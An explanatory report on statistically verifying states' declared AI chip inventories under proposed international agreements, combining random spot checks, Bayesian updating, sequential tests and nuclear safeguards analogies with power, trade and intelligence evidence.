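# Combining spot checks with power, trade and intelligence evidence to verify AI chip declarations

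## Chip declarations, diversion and the evidence an inspector has

AI chips are processors that carry out the huge volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable systems use thousands of these chips, mostly in large data centers, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. Some researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise advanced AI. Each member state would report its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would test a random sample of the entries, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium and plutonium. No such inspections exist for AI chips. If they did, an outside government would still have to judge how likely it is that a state has left chips out of its report, and the inspectors' findings would be only part of its evidence.

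### Why an agreement would count chips

AI chips are easier for a foreign government to track than a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, which happens inside a building and is hard to see from outside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on that basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think governments should halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to build it safely. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has already exceeded the upper limit, at about 4 × 10^24 operations.

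They argue that states could check these limits because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier model takes thousands of them. So the member states would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

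A rough calculation explains the cap. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need about three days.

This approach depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities under a cap on training, so their draft also restricts some research. They also expect verification to get harder with delay, as hardware spreads and chip production becomes less concentrated.

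Chip counts matter for much milder rules too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules such as a requirement that powerful models pass specified tests before wide release. They say inspectors have to establish both that the declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centers or hidden ones. A state could pass every test on its declared models and still train another model somewhere else, so even a treaty about model testing needs some account of where the chips are.

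### The declared inventory and two ways to cheat

The declared inventory is the list of AI chips, with their locations, that a state reports under an agreement. No agreed format exists, but an inspector can only test an entry that points to one physical object, so the list needs each chip's model, an identifier such as a serial number, and a location precise enough for the inspector to find the chip. It also needs constant updating, because chips fail, new ones arrive, and owners sell them or move them between buildings. A list that was accurate in January will contain honest mistakes by June, so an inspector who finds an empty slot has not necessarily found a violation.

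Diversion means keeping chips out of the agreement's oversight, and a state can do it in two ways.

- It can declare chips and then secretly take them from their declared site. These are removed chips. The state may leave a dummy or a cheaper processor in the slot, so an inspector has to establish that a chip is genuine as well as present.
- It can leave chips off the inventory from the start. These are never-declared chips. They might run in a hidden site, meaning a data center that is not on the declared inventory, or in many small collections.

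This distinction matters more than anything else in the statistics that follow, because an inspector who samples from the list can only draw chips that are on it. A large enough sample will probably include an entry whose chip has been removed, but even testing every entry can't reveal chips that were never declared. A state that plans its cheating before the first declaration therefore has a strong reason to leave chips off the list. Traces the chips left with their makers and shippers, or on an electricity grid, may still expose it.

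Running a forbidden training job on declared chips at their declared site is a different offence, and chip counts cannot reveal it because no chips are missing. Baker and colleagues propose other tools for detecting it, such as devices that record the traffic between chips.

### Four kinds of evidence

In a spot check, an inspector tests whether one randomly chosen declared chip is present and genuine. A clean round is a set of spot checks that finds every sampled chip in place. Power evidence comes from comparing the electricity a site uses, or the heat it gives off, with what its declared chips should need. It also helps in the search for undeclared sites. Trade evidence comes from comparing the chips that makers produced and exporters shipped with the chips that states declare. Intelligence is what governments learn from sources such as informants, intercepted communications and satellite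 images, including when they look and find nothing.

Trade records can expose a state that declares fewer chips than it bought, but they reveal little about chips that the state bought openly, declared and later moved. A power reading at a declared site could show that chips have been removed, if the drop is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Spot checks start from the state's own list, so inspectors have to rely on power, trade and intelligence evidence to find chips that were never declared.

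### Who has proposed combining them

Baker and colleagues have made the most developed case for stacking several methods. Their six layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors (such as power meters) attached to clusters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. This list overlaps only partly with the four kinds of evidence above, since it omits trade records and random checks of individual chips and includes satellite images only as a supplement. But their reasoning also applies to those four. They call the layers "largely independent" and claim that any one, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, so the others add redundancy.

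That claim depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose that two layers each miss a given violation 30% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both layers fail together only 9% of the time. If a single cause produces both misses, they can fail together as often as 30% of the time, in which case the second layer adds nothing. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A small and loyal crew would therefore weaken both. This is a problem because the personnel-based layers are the ones that governments could set up soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research on them advances a good deal, and much of that technology does not exist yet.

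Scher and colleagues propose a combination of evidence closer to the one considered here. Member states would find the world's existing chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, open-source research, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but say the political will is missing.

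The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. In the scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. One reader commented on the announcement that restricting giant clusters would not be enough if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress. The group has also made estimates about covert projects, which affect how much an inspector can conclude when intelligence finds no sign of one.

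None of these proposals is in force or, as far as the public record shows, under negotiation. The new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" covers model testing, human control and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even that, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

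### Two questions and one rule

Detection probability is the chance that a planned set of checks would find at least one missing chip if a stated number were missing. Inspection planners use it to judge whether they would catch a state that was cheating. They can calculate it before any inspection, and it does not indicate whether the state is honest.

A government deciding what to do next needs to know how likely it is that the declaring state is cheating, given all the evidence. A high detection probability helps answer this, but the answer also depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand and on what it has learned from other sources.

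Bayes' rule connects the two questions. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a claim is true before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

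Someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. In this season it rains on one night in five, so the prior odds are 0.25. The pavement outside is wet. It is wet 95% of the time after rain and 10% of the time without rain, because a street-cleaning truck sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so the posterior odds are about 2.4 and the probability of rain rises from 20% to 70%. If the pavement had been dry, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.056, and the probability would have fallen to about 1.4%. In the same way, an inspection that finds nothing wrong is evidence that a declaration is true, and it is stronger evidence the less likely that result would be if the declaration were false.

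When the government has several pieces of evidence, it multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, so two findings that each halve the odds together cut them to a quarter. This relies on the same independence assumption as before. The second ratio keeps its full value only if, given whether the state is cheating, the second finding doesn't depend on the first. Two intelligence reports that rely on the same informant, for example, count as roughly one report.

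### The running example

The calculations from here on use one imaginary state. It declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, which together draw about 1,000 megawatts (MW). Other governments fear that it has diverted 10,000 chips, equal to 1% of its declared total, which would draw about 10 MW. Before seeing any evidence, they put the probability of diversion at 10%.

All of these numbers are illustrative. The power figure assumes a round one kilowatt per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, and a real inventory with older or newer chips could need considerably more or less. The example uses 10,000 chips because, by the rough arithmetic above, that many could finish a run at Scher and colleagues' prohibited threshold in about three days. They would cost a little over $300 million at the 2025 price of an H100. Nobody has measured the 10% prior, and two governments looking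 at the same state could reasonably start with very different priors.

A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The table gives the effect of evidence of different strengths on that starting point.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Odds of diversion afterwards | Probability of diversion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
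| 0.1 | 1 to 90 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 to 900 | 0.11% |

Suppose the planner designs a round with a 90% detection probability, the only concern is removed chips, and the round comes back clean. The chance of that result was 10% if the state was diverting chips and 100% if it was honest and its records were in order. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, and the probability of diversion falls from 10% to 1.1%. A more suspicious government that started at 50% would end up at 9% after the same round, with the same 90% detection probability.

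If the concern is instead that a state has chips it never declared, a clean round of spot checks provides no evidence either way. A state with 10,000 undeclared chips would pass just as an honest state would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many chips the inspectors sample, and the probability stays at 10%.

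## What one clean round of spot checks shows

The strength of a clean round as evidence depends on how often a state that has removed chips would get through it anyway.

The calculation assumes a simple random sample of all declared chips, so every entry is equally likely to be checked and the state can't predict which ones will be. An inspector who tested many chips at each of a few sites would learn less per check if the missing chips all came from one or two sites. To keep the arithmetic simple, every entry on the imaginary state's list is one H100, so the list has 1,000,000 entries.

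### The chance of passing with chips missing

Suppose two chips on a list of ten are missing, and an inspector tests three different entries at random. The first passes with probability 8/10. Seven of the nine remaining entries are then genuine, so the second passes with probability 7/9, and the third then passes with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that the inspector finds nothing wrong.

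The same reasoning works for any list. If N is the number of declared chips, M the number missing and n the number of checks, then

P(clean) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. For the imaginary state, with 10,000 of its 1,000,000 chips missing and 300 checks, it gives 0.04902.

When the list is much longer than the sample, taking out the chips already tested hardly changes the odds for the next one. Every factor is then close to 1 − f, where f is the fraction of declared chips that is missing, and the formula shrinks to the binomial approximation:

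P(clean) ≈ (1 − f)^n

This gives 0.99^300 = 0.04904, which is the same for practical purposes. On the ten-chip list it gives 51% instead of 47%, so the approximation is poor for a short list. It errs on the cautious side because it slightly overstates the chance that a cheat goes undetected.

The approximation does not depend on N, so 300 checks are as informative about a list of ten million chips as about a list of one million if the same fraction is missing. But a government worries about the absolute number of missing chips, such as the 10,000 that could finish a prohibited training run in days. Ten thousand chips are 1% of a million but only 0.1% of ten million, so the required sample grows in proportion to the inventory.

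### From the chance of passing to the probability of diversion

An honest state with accurate records passes every check, so the likelihood ratio of a clean round is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% missing and n = 300 clean checks, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 0.111 × 0.049 = 0.0054, which lowers the probability of diversion from 10% to 0.54%.

The result depends heavily on how many chips the government suspects are missing. Each row below assumes a 10% prior and a million chips.

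| Chips missing if the state is cheating | Chance that 300 checks are all clean | Probability of diversion after 300 clean checks | Checks needed for a 90% detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | about 2 in 10 million | below 0.001% | 45 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.049 | 0.54% | 230 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.74 | 7.6% | about 2,300 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 0.97 | 9.7% | about 23,000 |

The 1% row matches a published estimate. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample. CNAS calculated that if 10,000 of a million chips were missing, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip (the exact threshold falls between 229 and 230). Reaching that level every six months would require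 inspecting about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS estimated that a program able to handle 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10–12 million annually.

CNAS's 90% figure is the probability that the spot checks would detect large-scale smuggling if it had happened. CNAS described it as 90% confidence that such smuggling had not happened, but that confidence also depends on how likely smuggling seemed before the checks. A government that was already 90% sure of large-scale smuggling would still put the probability at 47% after 229 clean checks.

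*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register that records each successive holder of an advanced chip. It argues, more loosely, that random audits "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion" because a data center for frontier training needs so many chips. That is right when the missing chips are a large fraction of a moderate inventory. But if 10,000 chips are missing from ten million, a state would pass 300 random checks about three times in four.

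### An early version for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used similar arithmetic to work out how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run. In his scheme, each chip saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model it is training. The chance that a check succeeds is the probability that the sampled chip took part in the run, multiplied by the probability that it saved a fingerprint while it did. He assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for thirty days has a 95% chance of carrying at least one.

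His results vary greatly with the size of the run. A run as large as the one behind Google's PaLM model would occupy roughly 1,000 H100s for a month. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks a year, or some 245 a month, to have a 90% chance of catching it among 100,000 chips. This is close to the 230 in the table above because the run uses about 1% of the chips. Catching a GPT-3-sized run among ten million chips would take 2.4 million checks a year.

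Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of 10^25 operations within thirty days would take about 232,000 checks a year. That would require 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

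Shavit designed his inspections to find forbidden use, but each would begin by confirming that the chip's serial number is the one requested, so it would also serve as a spot check. Cheating owners could pool their chips, each giving a small share to a joint run, so f would be tiny for an inspector who looked at only one owner. Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as though they had a single owner, which raises the number of checks.

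### Fakes that pass the test

So far every check on a missing chip has exposed it, but a replica in the slot might pass. Let s be the chance that a check notices a missing or fake chip. A single check can then come back clean in two ways. Either the chip is genuine, with probability 1 − f, or it is missing and the inspector fails to notice, with probability f × (1 − s). These add up to 1 − fs, so

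P(clean) ≈ (1 − fs)^n

If inspectors notice only half of all fakes, they are as likely to detect 1% of chips missing as they would be to detect 0.5% missing if they noticed every fake. The chance of passing 300 checks rises from 0.049 to 0.22, and a clean round lowers the probability of diversion to 2.4% instead of 0.54%. Doubling the sample to 600 would offset the missed fakes. If inspectors notice only one fake in ten, 300 clean checks are as weak as evidence as in the 0.1% row of the table.

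Nobody has published a measured value of s for AI chips, but US prosecutors have recently alleged an attempt to lower it. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of March 2026, the US Department of Justice alleged that three men conspired to send restricted AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the men staged thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, after two people had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that one of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026. Another, the co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro,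 has pleaded not guilty, and the third has not appeared in court. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

An inspector who only reads stickers would have an s close to zero against replicas like these, while one who switches the machines on would have a much higher s. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. Serial numbers on the chips may also be forgeable. They suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it.

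They also describe a cheaper check, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This suits export control, because smugglers would struggle to return a chip from another country in time. It suits a treaty less well, because a state could retrieve the chip from a hidden site on its own territory and deliver it the next day. To catch that, inspectors would have to see the chip in its declared slot after giving almost no warning.

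The formula also assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice a fake, but if all the replicas come from one workshop, an inspector whose test misses the first will probably miss the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' test catches every replica and a 50% chance that it catches none. The average s is still 0.5, but the chance of a clean round despite diversion is 0.5 × 0.049 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.52, and the probability of diversion falls only to 5.5%. More checks of the same kind cannot push it below 5.3%. Using a different kind of test on part of the sample would help more than enlarging the sample.

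### Honest lists with mistakes in them

An honest state can also fail a check if its list lags behind repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-center chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, if the state updates its list monthly, up to about 0.04% of the entries could be out of date. With 0.04% out of date, an honest state would fail at least one of 300 checks about 11% of the time.

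Stale entries barely affect what a clean round shows, because they make one less likely for honest and cheating states alike, and the effect cancels out of the likelihood ratio. They matter a lot when a round is not clean. With those figures, a round with at least one failure has a likelihood ratio of about 9, which raises a 10% prior probability of cheating to 50%.

CNAS estimated that AI chips in heavy use fail at about 5% a year, ten times the observed replacement rate. If owners replaced chips that often and still updated the list monthly, an honest state could fail about 70% of rounds, and a failure would be almost useless as evidence. Inspectors would need either a list that owners update within days or a way to confirm that a missing chip broke.

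### When nobody knows how many chips are missing

All of these results assume a single value of f, which a real government would not have. Even after the fact, estimates of diversion span a wide range. CNAS (2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and said the true total could be higher or lower.

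The government can spread its belief over many values of the diverted fraction, f, instead of choosing one. The usual way is to use the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The curve's height at f is proportional to f^(a−1) × (1 − f)^(b−1), and the distribution's mean is a/(a + b). A higher b puts more weight on small diversions.

The beta distribution is convenient because of how it responds to evidence. A run of n clean checks multiplies the height of the curve at each f by (1 − f)^n, and the result is another beta distribution with b + n in place of b. The chance of a clean round, averaged over every possible size of diversion, is also easy to compute when a = 1:

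P(clean) = b/(b + n)

Suppose the government expects a cheating state to have removed 1% of its chips on average, but is unsure of the exact share. Under a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 99, the chance of 300 clean checks is 99/399 = 0.25, five times the chance if the share were exactly 1%. A clean round then lowers the probability of diversion from 10% to 2.7%, rather than to 0.54%. It is weaker evidence because the distribution gives a 63% chance that the diversion is smaller than 1%, and spot checks usually miss small diversions.

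The government also learns about the likely size of any diversion. If the state is diverting chips despite the clean round, the expected number removed has fallen from 10,000 to 2,500. The probability that the state has removed more than 10,000 chips has dropped from 3.7% to about 0.05%. A government that could tolerate a few hundred missing chips, but not a secret training cluster, might reasonably care more about the 0.05% than about the 2.7% probability of any diversion.

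The choice of curve needs a defence, though, because a seemingly neutral one can overstate the evidence. Setting a = b = 1 makes every f from 0 to 100% equally likely, and three hundred clean checks would then take the 10% prior down to 0.04%. But that curve implies that half of all cheating states would remove more than half their declared chips, which three or four checks would probably catch. Most of the apparent strength of the evidence would therefore come from ruling out cheating on a scale nobody expected.

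### Chips that are not on the list

All the numbers above are for removed chips. A clean round has a likelihood ratio of 1 for chips that were never declared, so the government has to split its prior between the two ways of cheating. Suppose the imaginary state has a 90% chance of being compliant, a 5% chance of having removed 10,000 chips, and a 5% chance of having left chips off the list from the start.

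After 300 clean checks, the weight on removed chips shrinks to 0.05 × 0.049 = 0.0025, while the weights on compliance and on never-declared chips stay at 0.90 and 0.05. Dividing by the new total gives

P(compliant) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.0025 + 0.05) = 94.5%

If inspectors tested every chip on the list and found them all, the 0.0025 would fall to zero and the probability of compliance would be 0.90/0.95 = 94.7%. The first 100 checks would raise that probability from 90% to 92.9%, the next 200 would raise it to 94.5%, and the remaining 999,700 would add about a quarter of a percentage point. The probability of never-declared chips would rise from 5% to 5.3%, because the checks would have ruled out one of the alternatives.

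Nuclear inspectors have already run into this limit. Avellar and Grunewald say that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The standard agreements of the time gave the agency very limited means of checking for undeclared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It depended largely on states' own reports and on information that others volunteered, especially intelligence agencies. Additional agreements later gave it more power to look for undeclared sites.

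Writers on AI verification have mostly accepted this point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see the main purpose of data center inspections as ensuring that declared chips stay there. They would rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards to find undeclared ones. Shavit's scheme also includes supply chain monitoring, so that an owner can't buy extra chips and understate the total.

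The even split in the example probably overstates how much spot checks show, because more thorough sampling gives a cheating state more reason to leave chips off the list. If the government starts with a 1% probability that chips were removed and a 9% probability that some were never declared, 300 clean checks raise its confidence in compliance from 90% to 90.9%. Testing the whole list would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

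## Adding up spot checks over months and years

Under an agreement lasting years, inspectors would check the same state many times, and each clean round would multiply the odds of diversion by another likelihood ratio. Suppose the imaginary state either removed 10,000 chips before the first round or removed none, and nothing changes afterwards. One round of 300 clean checks lowers the probability of diversion from 10% to 0.54%. A second lowers it to 0.027% and a third to 0.0013%, the same probability as after a single round of 900 clean checks.

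Multiplying in this way overstates the evidence when the same unknown affects every round. With the earlier beta distribution for the share of chips removed, the first clean round has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, but the second has a weaker one of 399/699, or 0.57. This is because any diversion that got through the first round is probably small, so it will probably get through the second too. Two clean rounds leave the probability at 1.5%, whereas using 0.25 for both would give 0.7%. In the earlier example of replicas that have an even chance of all passing the test, the second round has a ratio of 0.96, so it adds almost no evidence.

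### How old checks lose their value

A state can also pass a round of spot checks and start removing chips the next day, so the government checking it has to give older evidence less weight over time. That government can do this in two steps each time it gets results from a new round.

1. Add the chance that diversion has begun. If p is the probability of diversion just after the last round, and h is the chance that a compliant state has started diverting chips since then, the probability is now p + h × (1 − p).
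2. Apply the new round. Convert that probability to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of the new result.

Suppose rounds are six months apart and h is 1%, so a compliant state has about a 2% chance of starting to cheat each year. This value of h is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for AI chips. After the first clean round, the probability that the state is cheating is 0.54%. Over the next six months it rises to 0.0054 + 0.01 × 0.9946, or 1.5%, and a second clean round lowers it to 0.08%. The table continues the calculation and adds a government that began with a 50% probability of cheating.

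| Clean round | Before and after, starting from 10% | Before and after, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% → 0.54% | 50% → 4.7% |
| Second | 1.5% → 0.08% | 5.6% → 0.29% |
| Third | 1.08% → 0.053% | 1.29% → 0.064% |
| Fourth | 1.05% → 0.052% | 1.06% → 0.053% |

By the fourth round the two governments agree, and the original prior no longer matters. From then on, the probability rises from about 0.05% just after each round to about 1% just before the next.

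The higher figure comes almost entirely from h. If inspectors doubled every sample to 600, the probability just after a round would fall to 0.0025%, but six months later it would be back at 1%. If h were 5%, the probability before each round would be 5.3%. So the time since the last check soon matters more than the total number of checks. A state that has passed ten rounds, or 3,000 checks, but was last checked two years ago has a 4% probability of diversion, compared with 0.54% for a state that started at 10% and passed its first 300 checks last week.

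### Spreading the checks out

With the same budget, inspectors could do 11 or 12 checks a week instead of 300 every six months. The probability of diversion would stay at about 0.3% instead of climbing from 0.05% to 1%.

Frequent checks help even more against a state that takes chips away and later puts them back. The two-step update doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that removed chips are still missing when the inspectors next arrive. Suppose the state removes 10,000 chips for 30 days. If inspectors make 300 checks on one random day in each six-month period, they have about a 16% chance of catching the absence. With weekly checks, the chance is about 39%. If the inspectors always come on a date the state knows in advance, the chance is zero.

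Nuclear inspectors set their schedules partly by how long cheating would take. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) reports that the IAEA bases its goals for timely detection on the "conversion time", an estimate of how long it takes to turn a given form of nuclear material into a weapon. The equivalent for AI chips could be as short as three days, the time 10,000 H100s would need for a prohibited run. Even weekly checks would have only a 5% chance of catching an absence that brief. Periodic sampling can catch a lasting diversion, but while it might deter a short one, it can't reliably interrupt it.

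Continuous monitoring would fill some of the gaps. Scher and colleagues would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper first check, in which trusted servers at known locations send short messages to a chip and time its replies. Since a signal takes time to travel, a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. They estimate that the server network would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, and would follow up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. The method has been tried on H100s only in rudimentary form. A state could fake a location by using faster connections than the servers expect, and moving chips to a hidden site near the declared one might not change the timing enough to notice.

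### Wald's sequential test

So far the inspectors have fixed the size of each round in advance. They could instead look at the result after every check and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Wald (1945) published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test also allows for honest mistakes in the list, because a single discrepancy adds to the evidence but doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

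The inspectors first choose two hypotheses to compare, here that the state is honest and that it has removed 1% of its chips. Suppose that 0.1% of an honest state's entries fail a check for innocent reasons, such as an unrecorded repair. If the state has removed 1% of its chips, about 1.1% of entries fail. The 0.1% is an assumption, between the 0.04% that the observed replacement rate suggests for a list updated monthly and the 0.4% that CNAS's higher failure estimate would imply.

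Next the inspectors choose the error rates they will tolerate, here a 5% chance of accusing an honest state and a 5% chance of clearing one that is diverting chips. Wald's rule converts these rates into two boundaries for a likelihood ratio, which the inspectors update after each check. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, they raise the alarm. If it falls to 1/19, they accept that the state is compliant. Between the boundaries, they check another chip.

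The arithmetic is easier with logarithms, because the inspectors can then add instead of multiplying. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the formula for results that are either pass or fail. In this example:

- A clean check adds ln(0.989/0.999), or −0.01006.
- A discrepancy adds ln(0.011/0.001), or +2.398.
- The boundaries are at +2.944 and −2.944.

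If every check is clean, the total reaches the lower boundary after 293 checks. Each discrepancy raises the total by the amount that 238 clean checks lower it, so a state with one discrepancy needs about 531 clean checks to pass. Two discrepancies add 4.80 to the total, enough to cross the alarm boundary unless at least 185 clean checks have already lowered it.

Stopping early reduces the number of checks needed. A fixed sample with similar error rates would need about 570 checks, with an alarm at three or more discrepancies. Wald's test needs about 365 on average if the state is honest and about 215 if it has removed 1% of its chips. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) notes that when the two hypotheses are fixed, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Physicists have also used the test to monitor a nuclear reactor through the antineutrinos it emits.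 With 1% error rates on each side, they needed about five hours of data to tell that the reactor had shut down, according to *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors with a Prototype Cubic Meter* (2008).

If a government thought there was a 10% chance of cheating, an alarm would raise that to 68%, which is a good reason to investigate but a weak one for ending a treaty. Inspectors also need a good estimate of how often an honest state's entries fail, because if the true rate is 0.4% and they assume 0.1%, they will raise a false alarm about 41% of the time. Before anyone relies on a test like this, inspectors would need to measure how accurate honest inventories are, perhaps during a trial period with no penalties for discrepancies.

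### Page's test for late and slow losses

Wald's test chooses between two fixed descriptions of the state. It assumes that the state was diverting chips either from the first check to the last or not at all, so it has the same weakness as simple multiplication.

If inspectors accept that a state is compliant but keep adding to the same running total, the state's good record delays detection of later cheating. For example, after 3,000 checks with three innocent discrepancies, the total is about −23. If the state then removes 10,000 chips, the total rises by only 0.016 per check on average, and the inspectors need about 1,600 more checks to reach the alarm boundary. At 600 checks a year, that would take more than two and a half years.

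Page's cumulative-sum test (1954) fixes this. Inspectors add and subtract the same amounts but reset the total to zero whenever it would drop below zero, so a long run of clean checks can cancel earlier suspicious results but can't offset later ones. With an alarm threshold of 4, an honest state would trigger a false alarm about once in 12,500 checks, or roughly every 20 years at 600 checks a year. After a sudden removal of 10,000 chips, the alarm would come after about 230 checks on average, or less than five months.

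Page's test doesn't need an estimate of h, so it is easier to write into a treaty than the two-step update, but it doesn't give a probability of diversion. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) compares it with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which falls between Page's test and the two-step update. That procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for every date on which the change could have started, which is close to what the two-step update does when h is very small.

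A state might try to escape either test by removing chips slowly. If it removed 1,000 chips before each round and no discrepancy had an innocent cause, 300 checks per round would have a 26% chance of finding a missing chip in the first round. By the fourth round, with 4,000 chips gone, the cumulative chance would be 95%. Removing chips slowly helps little here because removed chips stay missing, so the checks in each round can detect any chip removed so far.

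The state would do better to report working chips as broken, delete them from the inventory and move them to a hidden site, because spot checks of the remaining list would find nothing wrong. If chips failed at CNAS's rate of 5% a year, the state would scrap 50,000 a year anyway, and 5,000 false write-offs would raise that by only a tenth. Baker and colleagues propose sampling chips from manufacture to destruction, which would force the state to show inspectors the chips it reported as broken. Inspectors could also run Page's test on the number of write-offs, much as nuclear accountants have done with plutonium.

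### Near-real-time accounting in nuclear plants

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent nuclear fuel and separate out the plutonium. To check that none has gone missing, accountants calculate a material balance: the starting inventory plus what came in, minus what went out and what is left. If nobody has diverted plutonium, the true balance should be close to zero, but because of measurement errors the calculated balance rarely is.

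At a big plant these errors can hide enough plutonium for a weapon, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. For a yearly balance to have a 95% chance of catching a diversion, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the loss must be 3.3 times the error, or about 80 kg (the paper gives 92 kg, but 3.3 × 24 is 79).

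Near-real-time accounting tries to do better by closing the balance daily or weekly, using estimates in place of some measurements. It then applies sequential tests to the results. Burr and colleagues compared a yearly balance with Page's test, set to give one false alarm in about 20 years. The losses are in multiples of the standard measurement error.

| Loss | Chance that a yearly balance detects it | Chance that Page's test detects it |
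|---|---|---|
| 3.3, in a single accounting period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65, in a single accounting period | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3, spread evenly from month 7 of one year to month 6 of the next | 75% | 79% |

Page's test is far better at catching a modest, sudden loss, but it helps much less when the loss is slow. The yearly balance does badly in the last row because the thief splits the loss across two accounting years, and each half has a 50% chance of going undetected.

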